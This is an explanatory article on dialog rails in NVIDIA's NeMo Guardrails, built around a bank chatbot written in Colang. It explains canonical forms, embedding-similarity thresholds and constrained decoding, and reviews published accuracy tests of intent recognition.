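# Dialog rails: holding a language-model chatbot to predefined conversation paths

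## What dialog rails are and where they come from

A dialog rail is a rule that sets the next step in a chatbot's conversation and is enforced by a program outside the chatbot's language model. A bank might use one to make its chatbot check a customer's identity before blocking a card, instead of letting the model choose the order. The chip maker NVIDIA uses the name in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for controlling chatbots that it released in 2023. Most of the idea is older than the name, since developers of customer-service bots were writing conversation paths by hand well before language models could produce usable replies. Dialog rails apply that practice to bots that generate some or all of their replies with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

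### Chatbots built on a list of intents

Older bots divided the work among three components. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes this design and lists Rasa, Google's Dialogflow, Microsoft's LUIS and IBM's Watson among the platforms that use it. The first component takes an utterance, the raw text that the user or the bot produces in one turn, and assigns it an intent, a label from a closed list written by the developer. (In a looser sense that suits newer bots, an intent is what the user wants from a message.) This component also extracts details such as names and times, so "I need a taxi to the station" becomes the intent `book_taxi` with the destination "station". The second component, the dialogue manager, holds the logic for responding to the intent. In this example, it starts a booking and asks for the pick-up time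 and anything else that is missing. The third component produces the reply.

*Rasa* (Bocklisch, Faulkner and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop in detail for the open-source software of the same name. The software logged the intent and details of each message, and a component called the policy then chose the next action from a predefined list. These actions included sending a message, running a function such as a restaurant search, and waiting for the user. The policy kept choosing actions until it chose to wait. Developers supplied labelled sample utterances, sample dialogues called "stories", and hand-written reply templates, which they considered easier and more reliable than the neural text generators of 2017.

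Rasa trained its policy on the stories. The policy took the last few states of the conversation as input (three to six worked well for most problems) and gave each possible action a probability. Even in this older generation, the next step could therefore be a statistical guess, although other bots used fixed rules to choose it. With either method, the bot could pick the wrong reply, but only from replies that a developer had written beforehand.

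*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's toolkit, says this closed design gives tight control over the conversation but is rigid and takes a great deal of human effort. Google Cloud's *Training phrases*, a page of the Dialogflow manual, recommends at least 10 to 20 example phrases per intent. Even with far more examples, the labels were not dependable in the benchmark reported in *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (Liu, Eshghi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked crowd workers how they would put various requests to a home robot, collected 25,716 utterances under 64 intents, and tested the four platforms on a subset with up to 190 utterances per intent, nine tenths of them for training. The platforms scored between 0.855 and 0.882 for intents on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to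 1 and penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones, so roughly one message in seven or eight got the wrong label.

The score is a poor guide to present-day classifiers because the runs date from early 2018 and the test, with 64 intents across 21 subject areas, was harder than what a small bank bot would face. The platforms' structural limits matter more than the score. None of the four could assign two intents to one message, and none used earlier turns to interpret a fragment such as "the other one".

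The list of intents is also a problem. In their 2024 paper, Bocklisch and colleagues point out that a developer creates intents to match tasks, say `replace_card` and `block_card`, while a customer writes "I lost my wallet", which could belong to either. Once the list grows to several hundred intents, people find it hard to remember and reason about. Because the dialogue manager expects particular sequences of labels, changing one intent can also break a conversation elsewhere that used to work. Bocklisch and colleagues work at Rasa and were presenting the replacement for their own older design, so they had a reason to emphasize its faults. However, the earlier benchmark had also found the same failure to use context.

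### What changes when a model writes the replies

An LLM can respond to "I lost my wallet" without a predefined list, ask a sensible question about it, and write an answer that no template contains. This removes much of the manual work, but developers can no longer be sure that a person wrote every possible reply. Rebedea and colleagues list what can go wrong: users can easily lead a model off topic, a model can produce false or made-up statements, and a malicious user can word a message to override the developer's instructions (an attack known as prompt injection or jailbreaking).

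A bank also has a problem with procedure. If a model runs the whole conversation, it works out the steps of each task as it goes. Bocklisch and colleagues say such LLM "agents" suit open-ended assistance but don't give the developer control over the task logic. Industrial bots mostly have a known set of tasks and a fixed way of doing each, and Bocklisch and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on a language model to remember the steps and the conditions for branching. They were judging the models of early 2024, but written steps remain useful with better models because a developer can read them in advance and explain afterwards why the bot did what it did.

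### Training, prompt and program

Suppose that the bank wants its bot to stay out of politics. There are three places where it could put that constraint.

The first is the model's training. Model makers already train their models on responses that people have rated, and with enough of this data a model learns to decline certain topics. Rebedea and colleagues call such constraints embedded rails. They need no extra components, but each one requires a large set of human ratings, and the bank cannot easily change them once the model is running. A lighter form of tuning can embed rules for a single application, but those rules are still inside the model, where nobody can read them.

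The bank could also write the constraint into the prompt, the text that the software sends to the model along with the customer's message. An instruction such as "Do not discuss politics" takes a minute to add or change, but whether the bot then declines depends on how the model responds to that instruction alongside everything else in the prompt.

Or the bank can put a program between the customer and the model. The program recognizes a political question, finds the rule for it and makes a refusal the next step. Dialog rails work this way. Their rules are readable and can work with different models, and NVIDIA recommended them at the launch as a complement to training. Rebedea and colleagues reported that using dialog rails in the 2023 version of the toolkit took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call to the model. They also advised developers against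 relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

The separation between prompt and program is only partial. NeMo Guardrails does much of its work by prompting the model, for instance to interpret a message, and NVIDIA describes dialog rails as influencing "how the LLM is prompted". The rule is outside the model, but applying it may depend on the model's answer, and a wrong answer can put the conversation on the wrong path or on no predefined path at all.

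### NeMo Guardrails, Colang and the five kinds of rail

NVIDIA made the toolkit public on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). In *Right on Track*, the company's announcement, Cohen called it the product of several years' research and described three kinds of boundary: topical (keeping a customer-service bot from answering questions about the weather), safety (accurate and appropriate answers) and security (connections only to outside applications known to be safe). The research paper, presented at the EMNLP conference that December, instead divided rails into topical rails and execution rails. Its topical rails, including those for "complex dialogue policies", are largely what the documentation now calls dialog rails.

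The present division has five kinds and goes by the point at which a rail acts. The bank examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of rail | When it acts | What it might do at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Input | When the user's message arrives | Mask a card number before the model receives it |
| Retrieval | After a search of the bank's documents | Drop a passage from an old price list |
| Dialog | Once the software has worked out what the message means | Ask which card, check identity, then block the card |
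| Execution | Before and after the bot runs an action | Check the details of the call that blocks the card |
| Output | After the bot has produced a reply | Hold back a reply that contains someone else's data |

Four of these inspect something that already exists (a message, a passage, a call or a reply) and let it through, change it or stop it, while a dialog rail selects what happens next. Both input and dialog rails can turn away a question about politics, so NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists both under topic control. But with the lost card, the bot has to ask for the card, wait for the answer and verify the customer in that order. Checking each message separately for forbidden content can't enforce that order, because it doesn't keep track of where the conversation stands.

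Developers write dialog rails in Colang, a modelling language that NVIDIA created for this purpose and that mixes plain English with Python. Its central unit is the flow, a sequence of user messages, bot messages and actions, with branches where needed. An action is code that the bot can run, for example to query a database or block a card.

Colang has two versions. The developers expected version 2.0 to leave beta and become the default with release 0.11.0 of the toolkit, according to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.9.0*, a copy of their release notes. But NVIDIA still listed Colang 1.0 as the default at release 0.21.0, and its *Colang 2.0 Guide* still describes version 2.0 as a beta.

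Dialog rails are a minority use of the toolkit. NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common, and recent development has focused on them. The toolkit now has two engines, which NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* compares. IORails, the engine optimized for speed, runs input, output and tool-call checks without the Colang runtime, so it cannot run dialog rails. A bot that needs dialog rails runs on the full engine, LLMRails. Many of the version 0.24 changes listed in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* concern IORails.

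When a message reaches the dialog rails, the software handles it in three stages. It first reduces the message to a canonical form, a short standard phrase for its meaning, such as "report lost card". Some NVIDIA pages call this an intent, which can be confusing because older bots chose intents from a closed list, while a model can generate a canonical form that no developer defined. The flow engine, the program that tracks which flows are active, then determines the next step. Finally, the software sends a reply, which either comes from the script or is generated by the model. Each stage may need a call to the LLM, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*.

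### A bank bot in three flows

A small example will serve for all the parts that follow. The bot belongs to a bank and has three flows, for a lost card, a balance enquiry and a question about politics. The banking tasks are ordinary ones for scripted bots: *ADL* (2025), a paper on another language for writing chatbots, takes as its case study a Rasa bot for retail banking that checks balances and blocks cards, among other things. In Colang 1.0 the flows look like this:

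```
define flow report lost card
  user report lost card
  bot ask which card
  user specify card
  $verified = execute check_identity
  if $verified
    $blocked = execute block_card
    bot confirm card blocked
  else
    bot refuse unverified request

define flow ask balance
  user ask balance
  $verified = execute check_identity
  if $verified
    $balance = execute get_balance
    bot report balance
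  else
    bot refuse unverified request

define flow ask about politics
  user ask about politics
  bot decline politics
```

The syntax follows NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*. A line beginning with `user` stands for a customer message with the canonical form named on that line, and a line beginning with `bot` stands for a message from the bot. The keyword `execute` runs an action and stores the result in a variable, whose name starts with a dollar sign. Indentation marks what belongs to each branch, as in Python.

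The bank's programmers write the actions `check_identity`, `block_card` and `get_balance` in Python, outside the Colang script, and connect them to the bank's systems. An action can read the conversation history, so `block_card` can find out which card the customer named. The first flow confirms the block without testing `$blocked`, so the bot could confirm a block even if the call to the bank's system failed. A real script would need another `if` to test `$blocked` before confirming.

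The flows refer to messages that the developer defines separately, by example:

```
define user report lost card
  "I lost my card"
  "My card is missing"

define bot report balance
  "Your balance is $balance."
```

The quoted lines under `define user` are samples of what a customer might type, and the other three user messages in the script also need samples. The quoted line under `define bot` is the chatbot's reply, with the balance filled in from the variable. If a developer gives several replies, the software picks one at random. The user definitions also turn on the dialog rails, because the toolkit runs its dialog stage only if the configuration defines at least one user message, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*.

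## How a user message is turned into a canonical form

The bank bot can start its lost-card flow only after the software has reduced a customer's message to the phrase `report lost card`. Customers instead write "I lost my card", "my wallet's gone", or something the developer never thought of. The idea of putting a standard phrase between people's wording and a program's instructions comes from semantic parsing, the field concerned with converting sentences into formal queries a computer can run.

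### Standard phrases for database questions

A semantic parser converts a question into a database query. For the question "what is the newest published article?", the query ranks the articles in a publications database by date and returns the top one. Researchers train parsers on example questions, but a new database has no users to collect questions from. In *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, Wang, Berant and Liang (2015) started from the queries instead. A developer spent about 30 minutes giving each property in the database an English name, such as "publication date". A general-purpose grammar then combined these names into a few hundred queries and produced an English version of each, called the canonical utterance. For the newest article, it was "article that has the largest publication date".

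Crowd workers then rewrote the canonical utterances in their own words, which took about five hours. Ten workers saw each utterance, and after merging and deleting duplicates the researchers had 12,602 examples in seven subject areas. They checked 20 examples per area by hand and found that 17% were inaccurate. The parsers they trained on this data reached an average accuracy of 59%.

Using clumsy English as an intermediate step helps because it is hard to write a grammar that covers everything people might say, while a small grammar can produce one sentence for each query. Converting a canonical utterance to a query is then mechanical, and the remaining problem is to paraphrase one piece of English as another. The collection, now called the Overnight dataset, has about eight natural paraphrases for each canonical utterance, according to *Unsupervised Dual Paraphrasing for Two-stage Semantic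 Parsing* (2020). For example, the grammar has a single expression for "larger", but people wrote "more than", "higher" or "at least".

### From intent labels to short phrases

Sreedhar and Parisien (2022), in *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, brought the idea to chatbots in a looser form, without the grammar or the formal queries. They took the intent labels of an ordinary chatbot dataset and rewrote each one by hand as a short phrase, which they called a canonical form. For example, `check_balance` became "check balance in bank account" and `transfer_money` became "transfer money to bank account". Both researchers later co-wrote the paper on NeMo Guardrails.

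Sreedhar and Parisien reasoned that a language model can do more with a phrase than with a terse label because it has learned from enormous amounts of ordinary English. Very long descriptions, however, make the model more likely to invent things. The new labels also changed the task from picking an entry from a list, as an intent classifier does, to generating the phrase word by word.

The researchers used NVIDIA's Megatron-GPT in three sizes, with 345 million, 1.3 billion and 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They kept those parameters fixed and used p-tuning, which trains a much smaller network to produce artificial tokens. Tokens are the word-sized pieces in which a model processes text, but the artificial ones are lists of numbers that don't correspond to words. The software put 100 of them before each message to steer the model toward the right kind of answer.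 For comparison, the researchers trained BERT-Large, an older language model, as an ordinary intent classifier.

The messages came from two datasets. One was Schema Guided Dialogue, a collection of conversations about travel, weather, music and similar subjects. The researchers used 37 of its intents. The other was the set of home-robot requests, with 64 intents, that Liu and colleagues had used to compare the commercial platforms. Because a generated phrase often differed from the expected one by a word or two, the researchers matched it to the most similar phrase on the list before scoring it.

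When the training and test messages covered the same subjects, the new method had only a modest advantage. BERT's accuracy was 0.88 on the first dataset and 0.91 on the second. The smallest GPT model was slightly worse (0.87 and 0.88), and the largest was better (0.95 and 0.94). The advantage was bigger when labelled messages were scarce. With 30 examples per intent from Schema Guided Dialogue, the smallest GPT model reached 0.84 and BERT 0.773.

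The more interesting test removed whole subjects from the training data. A classifier like BERT cannot handle such a subject at all, because it can only choose among labels that it saw in training. A generative model can put together a new phrase. After training on flight messages with forms such as "buy flight roundtrip tickets", it can respond to "Get me a return trip on the bus" with "buy bus roundtrip tickets". These are the accuracies of the largest model on the missing subjects, first with no examples and then after further tuning on a few:

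| Missing subject | No examples | 10 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus booking | 0.787 | 0.942 | 0.975 |
| Hotel reservation | 0.467 | 0.939 | 0.970 |
| Smart-home devices | 0.022 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Media playback | 0.012 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The training data for the first two rows included flight bookings and restaurant reservations, which resemble the missing subjects. For the last two rows it contained nothing similar, and without examples the model did no better than chance. So the model could adapt the forms it had learned to a similar subject, but couldn't predict the developer's name for something entirely new. A few examples made up most of the difference.

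The wording of a form also strongly affected accuracy. Sreedhar and Parisien first wrote the form for one-way flights as "search tickets for flight one way". Because bus passengers also write about tickets, the models mistook bus messages for flight messages, and the largest model's accuracy on bus messages was only 0.21. It rose to 0.787 after the researchers changed the form to "search for flights one way". Even with the original wording, adding ten bus messages as examples raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.08 to 0.76.

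The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using phrases instead of terse labels. Its only comparison model was BERT, and Sreedhar and Parisien don't report any test in which the GPT models generated the terse labels. The ticket test comes closest, but it compares one phrase with another. The models were very small by today's standards and were tuned for the task, so the figures can't be applied to a large model that only receives a prompt.

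Based on these results, Sreedhar and Parisien advise using the same verbs for similar requests, building the phrases in the same way, and keeping them close to natural English. If the bank later wants to handle declined cards, `report declined card` would be a good name to add alongside `report lost card`. `card problem` would be a poor choice because it has something in common with every message about a card.

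### How a canonical form differs from an intent label

NeMo Guardrails adopted the canonical forms without the tuning. It puts some examples in the prompt and relies on the model to continue the pattern. Rebedea and colleagues wrote in 2023, however, that they planned to release tuned models for this step.

The developer's forms guide the LLM but do not limit it as a list of intents limits a classifier. If a customer writes "my card was declined in Spain", none of the bank bot's four user forms (`report lost card`, `specify card`, `ask balance` and `ask about politics`) fits. A classifier with those four labels and no "other" label would have to choose one, probably `report lost card`. An LLM can write `report declined card`, a form that no developer defined. No flow in the script begins with that form, but at least the bot doesn't start the procedure for a lost card.

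The same freedom causes trouble when the model understands the message but words the form differently. If it writes `report missing card` for "I can't find my card", a program that looks for an exact match won't find the lost-card flow. Rebedea and colleagues saw some models, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, produce a wider variety of forms even with examples in the prompt. They suggested matching such forms by similarity, which is also how Sreedhar and Parisien had scored theirs. But a match loose enough to turn `report missing card` into `report lost card` might also turn `report declined card` into `report lost card`, which would remove the advantage over a closed list.

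### The default method: similar examples and a prompt

By default, the toolkit computes an embedding of every sample message under a `define user` heading before any customer writes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The default embedding model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, according to NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*. It is separate from the LLM and only produces embeddings.

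When a message comes in, the software computes its embedding too and looks for the closest samples. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes what happens next: the software takes the five closest samples with their canonical forms, puts them into a prompt and asks the LLM for the form of the new message. The prompt has four parts, which are a general instruction, a sample conversation written by the developer, the five samples, and the conversation so far. For the bank bot it might look like this, with the two conversations left out and the samples invented:

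```
Below is a conversation between a bank's assistant and
a customer. The assistant helps with cards and balances.

# This is how a conversation can go:
[sample conversation, with a form under each message]

# This is how the user talks:
user "My card is missing"
  report lost card

user "I lost my card"
  report lost card

user "It's my debit card"
  specify card

user "The card for my savings account"
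  specify card

user "How much money do I have?"
  ask balance

# This is the current conversation:
[earlier messages, with their forms]
user "I can't find my card"
```

The prompt stops where the canonical form should go. Every earlier customer message has an indented phrase below it, so the model will most likely continue with another phrase of that kind, in this case `report lost card`. The toolkit also has a function that takes two turns from the sample conversation to "seed" the current one, which makes the format easier for the model to follow, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.llm.generation*. Without it, the model would have no earlier turns to copy when handling the first message of a conversation.

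Rebedea and colleagues ran this step at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. This suits the step because the same message should lead to the same form every time. They wrote the prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, and made similar prompts for other models. Developers can also supply their own prompts.

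The five samples are the ones closest to the user's message, and several can belong to the same form. In NVIDIA's own example, a bot that answers questions about employment statistics, all five belong to just two forms. For a bot with dozens of forms, the samples leave out most of the developer's list. If the search misses the right form, it may be missing from the prompt unless it occurs in the sample conversation or earlier in the chat. The model can still infer what the customer means, but it has to make up a name for it. The search also has no minimum score by default, so the prompt for a question about the weather would still include five samples about cards and balances.

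But unlike the older platforms, the model gets the conversation so far. If the bot asks which card is missing and the customer answers "the blue one", the message means little by itself, but the bot's question makes `specify card` a reasonable choice. The history helps only at this second stage, because the software selects the samples by their similarity to the latest message alone.

After the model writes the form, the software records it as an event that the flow engine can act on. NVIDIA also offers a "single call" mode, in which the model produces the form, the next step and the reply together. This saves time and tokens, but the model can then only predict a bot message as the next step, and cannot run an action in response to a form it has just made up.

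### Matching by embeddings alone

A developer can also leave the LLM out of this stage by turning on the setting `embeddings_only`. The software then finds the sample message closest to the customer's message and uses that sample's canonical form, which is faster because it avoids a call to the model. The setting is off by default, and NVIDIA advises developers to use it only if they have supplied enough examples.

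The software needs a measure of closeness for this, and it uses cosine similarity. Schubert, in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the standard formula, which for two embeddings x and y with n numbers each is:

```
                     x1*y1 + x2*y2 + ... + xn*yn
cos(x, y) = -----------------------------------------------
            sqrt(x1² + ... + xn²) * sqrt(y1² + ... + yn²)
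```

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their direction counts. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom line is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

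The software finds the sample most similar to the message. If their similarity score is at or above the similarity threshold, the software assigns that sample's canonical form to the message. Otherwise, it uses a fallback. Because a single close sample is enough for a match, one badly chosen sample can lead the software to assign the wrong form.

NVIDIA uses a threshold of 0.75 in its documentation and recommends raising it to 0.8 if the bot produces false positives, meaning messages that match a form they don't belong to. In this example, the scores are invented and both messages are closest to the sample "My card is missing":

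| Customer's message | Score (invented) | Result at 0.75 | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't find my card" | 0.82 | `report lost card` | `report lost card` |
| "my card was declined in Spain" | 0.77 | `report lost card` | Fallback |

At a threshold of 0.75, the second customer enters the lost-card flow. The bot asks which card, checks the customer's identity and blocks a card the customer still has, possibly their only one on the trip. At 0.8 the software rejects the match, but a customer who has lost a card and whose message scores 0.78 now goes to the fallback too. No threshold can separate the two kinds of message if their scores overlap.

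What the fallback does depends on another setting. If the developer leaves it empty, the software passes the message to the LLM, which generates a form by the default method. The bank then pays for a model call only when the quick match fails, and the customer in Spain may get `report declined card`. The developer can instead enter a fixed phrase, which the software assigns to every message below the threshold:

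```
rails:
  dialog:
    user_messages:
      embeddings_only: True
      embeddings_only_similarity_threshold: 0.8
      embeddings_only_fallback_intent: "ask something else"
```

The bank could write a flow for `ask something else` that offers to connect the customer to an employee. Every message then gets a form that the developer has defined, so the bot again has a closed list of intents, with one extra label for messages that match none of the others. The bot is predictable, but it gives the customer in Spain the same answer as someone who asks about the weather.

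Embedding-only matching also ignores the rest of the conversation. A "yes" in reply to "Is it your debit card?" gets the same form as a "yes" in reply to "Do you want to hear your balance?" because the two have the same embedding. The answer "the blue one" will match `specify card` only if the developer has provided a similar sample. This is a serious limitation for a flow that asks the customer questions. Passing low-scoring messages to the LLM solves only part of the problem, because a "yes" that matches a sample perfectly never reaches the LLM.

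NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* shows no default for the threshold, so anyone who turns on the setting has to choose a value. Developers should be careful with 0.75 and 0.8, because the right value depends on the embedding model. A developer who replaces all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with one of OpenAI's embedding models, which the toolkit also supports, should test the threshold again.

The current version of the software ranks the samples by their exact cosine but, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.embeddings.basic*, converts the cosine to a score compatible with Annoy before comparing it with the threshold. Annoy is a search library that Spotify uses for music recommendations, and an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers* lists it as the tool that did the searching. Annoy works with distances, which its description on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages,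 gives as sqrt(2 − 2 cos). This is the straight-line distance between two embeddings after scaling both to length 1, and it ranges from 0 for identical directions to 2 for opposite ones.

A distance must be inverted to serve as a similarity score, and the result can be quite far from the cosine. Suppose the score is 1 minus half the distance. A score of 0.75 then means a distance of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.875, and a score of 0.8 means a cosine of 0.92. A developer who copies a cosine cutoff from another program into the configuration could get a much stricter or looser rule than intended.

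### Making the model choose from a list

A third method, which is not among the dialog settings in NVIDIA's schema, keeps the LLM but prevents it from inventing forms. Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, developed it at Microsoft for the kind of database questions that Wang and colleagues had worked on. They had GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, paraphrase a question as a canonical utterance, while a program restricted what the model could write.

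The restriction works one token at a time. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The program removes all those that cannot continue any entry on the list, and the model's probabilities decide among the rest. To find the permitted tokens quickly, the program stores the list as a trie, a tree in which entries with the same beginning share a branch. For the bank bot's four user forms, with whole words in place of tokens, it looks like this:

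```
start
├── report
│   └── lost
│       └── card
├── specify
│   └── card
└── ask
    ├── balance
    └── about
        └── politics
```

At the start, the model can write only `report`, `specify` or `ask`. After `ask` it can write `balance` or `about`, and after `report` only one continuation is possible. Every path ends in one of the four forms.

This handles differences in wording. If the model would otherwise have written `report missing card` for "I can't find my card", the program removes `missing` and the model continues with `lost`, which is what the developer wanted. But the same thing happens with "my card was declined in Spain". The model might start with `report` because it would go on to write `report declined card`. The program removes `declined`, the model can only continue with `lost`, and the bot ends up with a valid form for something the customer never reported. The trie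 contains only the spellings of the permitted forms and doesn't depend on the customer's message, so the program cannot use it to distinguish harmless corrections from harmful ones.

Shin and colleagues reduced the risk of committing to a wrong first word by keeping the ten most promising partial answers at each token and choosing among them at the end. This helps if the right form is on the list but begins with a different word from the one the model ranks first. It doesn't help the customer in Spain, because all four forms on the list are wrong. The bank could add `ask something else` to the list, but the model would still have to rank it above the other four.

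The measurements on the Overnight dataset support this. For each of eight subject areas, Shin and colleagues gave the system 200 example questions, from which it put up to 20 relevant ones into the prompt. This resembles the later method in NeMo Guardrails, except that GPT-3 was used to select the relevant examples. The researchers also considered using embeddings and found no difference large enough to matter. They counted a query as correct if running it on the database returned the right result.

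Averaged over the eight areas, GPT-3 scored 0.77 with the restriction and 0.63 without it. The restriction helped in every area, although some of the gain may have come from keeping ten partial answers, since most of the unrestricted runs kept only one. The restriction guaranteed that every output was on the list, but scores still ranged from 0.89 for questions about restaurants to 0.62 for those about the positions of toy blocks, where more than a third of the answers were well formed but wrong.

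Plain English helped here too. GPT-3's average fell from 0.77 to 0.66 when it had to write the formal queries directly, under the same kind of restriction. This is better evidence for plain-English phrasing than Sreedhar and Parisien's experiment, because the model, examples and restriction stayed the same and only the target language changed. But the formal queries used a programming-style notation full of brackets, so the result doesn't show how much a phrase like "check balance in bank account" gains over `check_balance`.

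In a further test on calendar questions, Shin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any of the system's five best candidates was right, and the score rose to 0.98. Most of the errors had come from ranking a wrong candidate above the right one. They envisioned a person picking the correct candidate while preparing training data. A bank bot could similarly ask the customer to choose between two likely meanings before it blocks a card.

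## How often the right form is found

The lost-card flow doesn't help a customer whose message gets the wrong form. In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues measured how often NeMo Guardrails finds the right form with its default method, in which the LLM reads the five closest samples and writes a form. Their scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but the differences between their runs still help explain where the method fails.

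### The 2023 test

The researchers used two public collections of messages already sorted by intent. The banking set has 77 intents, many of them similar, and the chit-chat set has 76 intents for small talk. They turned each intent into a canonical form with a simple flow and set aside up to three messages per intent for testing, which gave 231 banking messages and 226 chit-chat messages. The remaining messages served as samples, although in some runs they stored only three or one per form.

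The researchers scored the forms in two ways. Under exact matching, the model had to write the expected form word for word. Under similarity matching, if a form had no exact match, the testing tool replaced it with the most similar form on the developer's list, as long as the similarity was above 0.6. This threshold applies to the forms the model writes, while the one in the embeddings-only setting applies to customers' messages. The table gives the percentage of right forms, with a dash where the researchers published no figure.

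| Model | Samples per form | Banking, exact | Banking, similar | Chit-chat, exact | Chit-chat, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | All | 77 | 82 | 89 | 89 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 65 | – | 82 | – |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 50 | – | 65 | – |
| llama2-13b-chat | All | 76 | – | 87 | – |
| falcon-7b-instruct | All | 70 | 76 | 81 | 81 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | All | 38 | 73 | 44 | 56 |
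| dolly-v2-3b | All | 32 | 62 | 65 | 78 |

The test has only 231 messages, so chance noticeably affects the scores. The standard error of a score p on n messages is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.028 for p = 0.77 and n = 231. The 95% range is 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either way, so text-davinci-003 could easily have scored 73% or 81% on a different sample of banking messages. The one-point gap between it and llama2-13b-chat is therefore too small to show a difference between the models, but the drop from 77% to 50% is far too large to be chance.

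### What raised and lowered the scores

The largest gain from similarity matching in the table is for gpt-3.5-turbo on banking, from 38% to 73%. The model had apparently identified the intent of many messages but worded the forms differently from the samples, as with `report missing card`, which fails to start the lost-card flow. Similarity matching corrected those forms. It helped text-davinci-003 less because that model mostly copied the samples' wording and made fewer such errors. A bot that looks only for exact matches is likely to get results like those in the "exact" columns, however well its model interprets customers' messages.

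Storing fewer samples lowered scores because the prompt includes only the five samples most similar to the customer's message. With one sample per form, the right form can appear there only if that single sentence resembles the message. "My card is missing" is close to "I can't find my card" but much less close to "someone took my wallet". Each additional sample gives another chance of a close match. Rebedea and colleagues recommend at least three samples per form, but with three, text-davinci-003 still scored 12 points lower than with all the samples.

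The researchers also checked whether the bot chose the right next step, and here the scores were often higher than for the forms themselves. These are the banking results:

| Model | Samples per form | Form, exact | Next step, exact | Form, similar | Next step, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | All | 77 | 83 | 82 | 84 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 50 | 63 | – | – |
| falcon-7b-instruct | All | 70 | 75 | 76 | 78 |
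| gpt-3.5-turbo | All | 38 | 45 | 73 | 73 |
| dolly-v2-3b | All | 32 | 40 | 62 | 64 |

A wrong form can still lead to the right next step because, when no flow fits, the toolkit prompts the LLM to propose a step, using the developer's flows as a guide. If the model has written `report missing card`, it may propose `bot ask which card` because the flow for `report lost card` continues that way. Two forms can also share a next step, so confusing them doesn't affect that step. The first explanation probably accounts for most of the gain, since the gain shrinks once similarity matching has corrected the wording. It falls from six points to two for text-davinci-003, and from seven to none for gpt-3.5-turbo.

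The next steps in this test were all bot messages, so the researchers did not measure how often the software would choose the right action, such as `check_identity`.

NVIDIA's documentation page *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* has since extended the table with runs that use a shorter prompt. The shorter prompt raised exact-match accuracy on banking from 77% to 86% for text-davinci-003 and from 73% to 86% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so a change of prompt could matter as much as a change of model. When text-davinci-003 produced the form, next step and reply in a single call, it scored 75% on the form and 81% on the next step, close to the 77% and 83% it reached with separate calls. These figures give little reason to think that separate calls are necessary for the improvement that Rebedea and colleagues attributed to each of the three stages.

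The highest score for banking forms in the extended table is 92%, from Google's text-bison with similarity matching. The same run chose the right next step in 94% of cases. Some entries are less stable than they look. Google's gemini-1.0-pro scored 89% with exact matching and 88% with similarity matching. The drop probably comes from differences between runs, because the tool changes only forms that had no exact match and so should never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The page lists dolly-v2-3b at 80% for exact matches on chit-chat, against 65% in the research paper, with no explanation of the difference.

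A larger limitation of all these tests is that every message belonged to a form the developer had already defined. The testing tool takes its messages from the samples in the bot's own configuration, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.evaluate_topical*. The results therefore don't show how often a message outside those forms, such as "my card was declined in Spain", would get a new form such as `report declined card`, and how often it would get `report lost card`. The scores also count all wrong forms equally, whether they trigger no action or start the procedure for blocking a card.

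### Messages that fit none of the forms

A message is out of scope if its meaning fits none of the forms or intents that the developer defined. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for studying such messages, now called CLINC150. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 in-scope messages for 150 intents in ten subject areas, including banking and credit cards. The dataset also has 1,200 messages that fit none of the intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The researchers kept 1,000 of these for testing.

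The out-of-scope messages took the most work. When the researchers asked for requests outside the 150 intents, only about 69% of the requests they received were outside them. They wanted messages that a user with a vague idea of the bot's abilities might send, which are harder to recognize than random text from another source.

Larson and colleagues tested several classifiers and three ways of rejecting out-of-scope messages. The first added a 151st label, trained on out-of-scope examples. The second rejected any message for which the classifier's highest probability fell below a threshold. The third used a separate classifier to sort messages into in-scope and out-of-scope before the main one ran, but it was no better overall. The table gives some results for the first two. Out-of-scope recall is the percentage of out-of-scope messages that the system recognized as such.

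| Classifier | Way of rejecting | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Extra label, 100 examples | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| BERT | Extra label, 250 examples | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| BERT | Threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |
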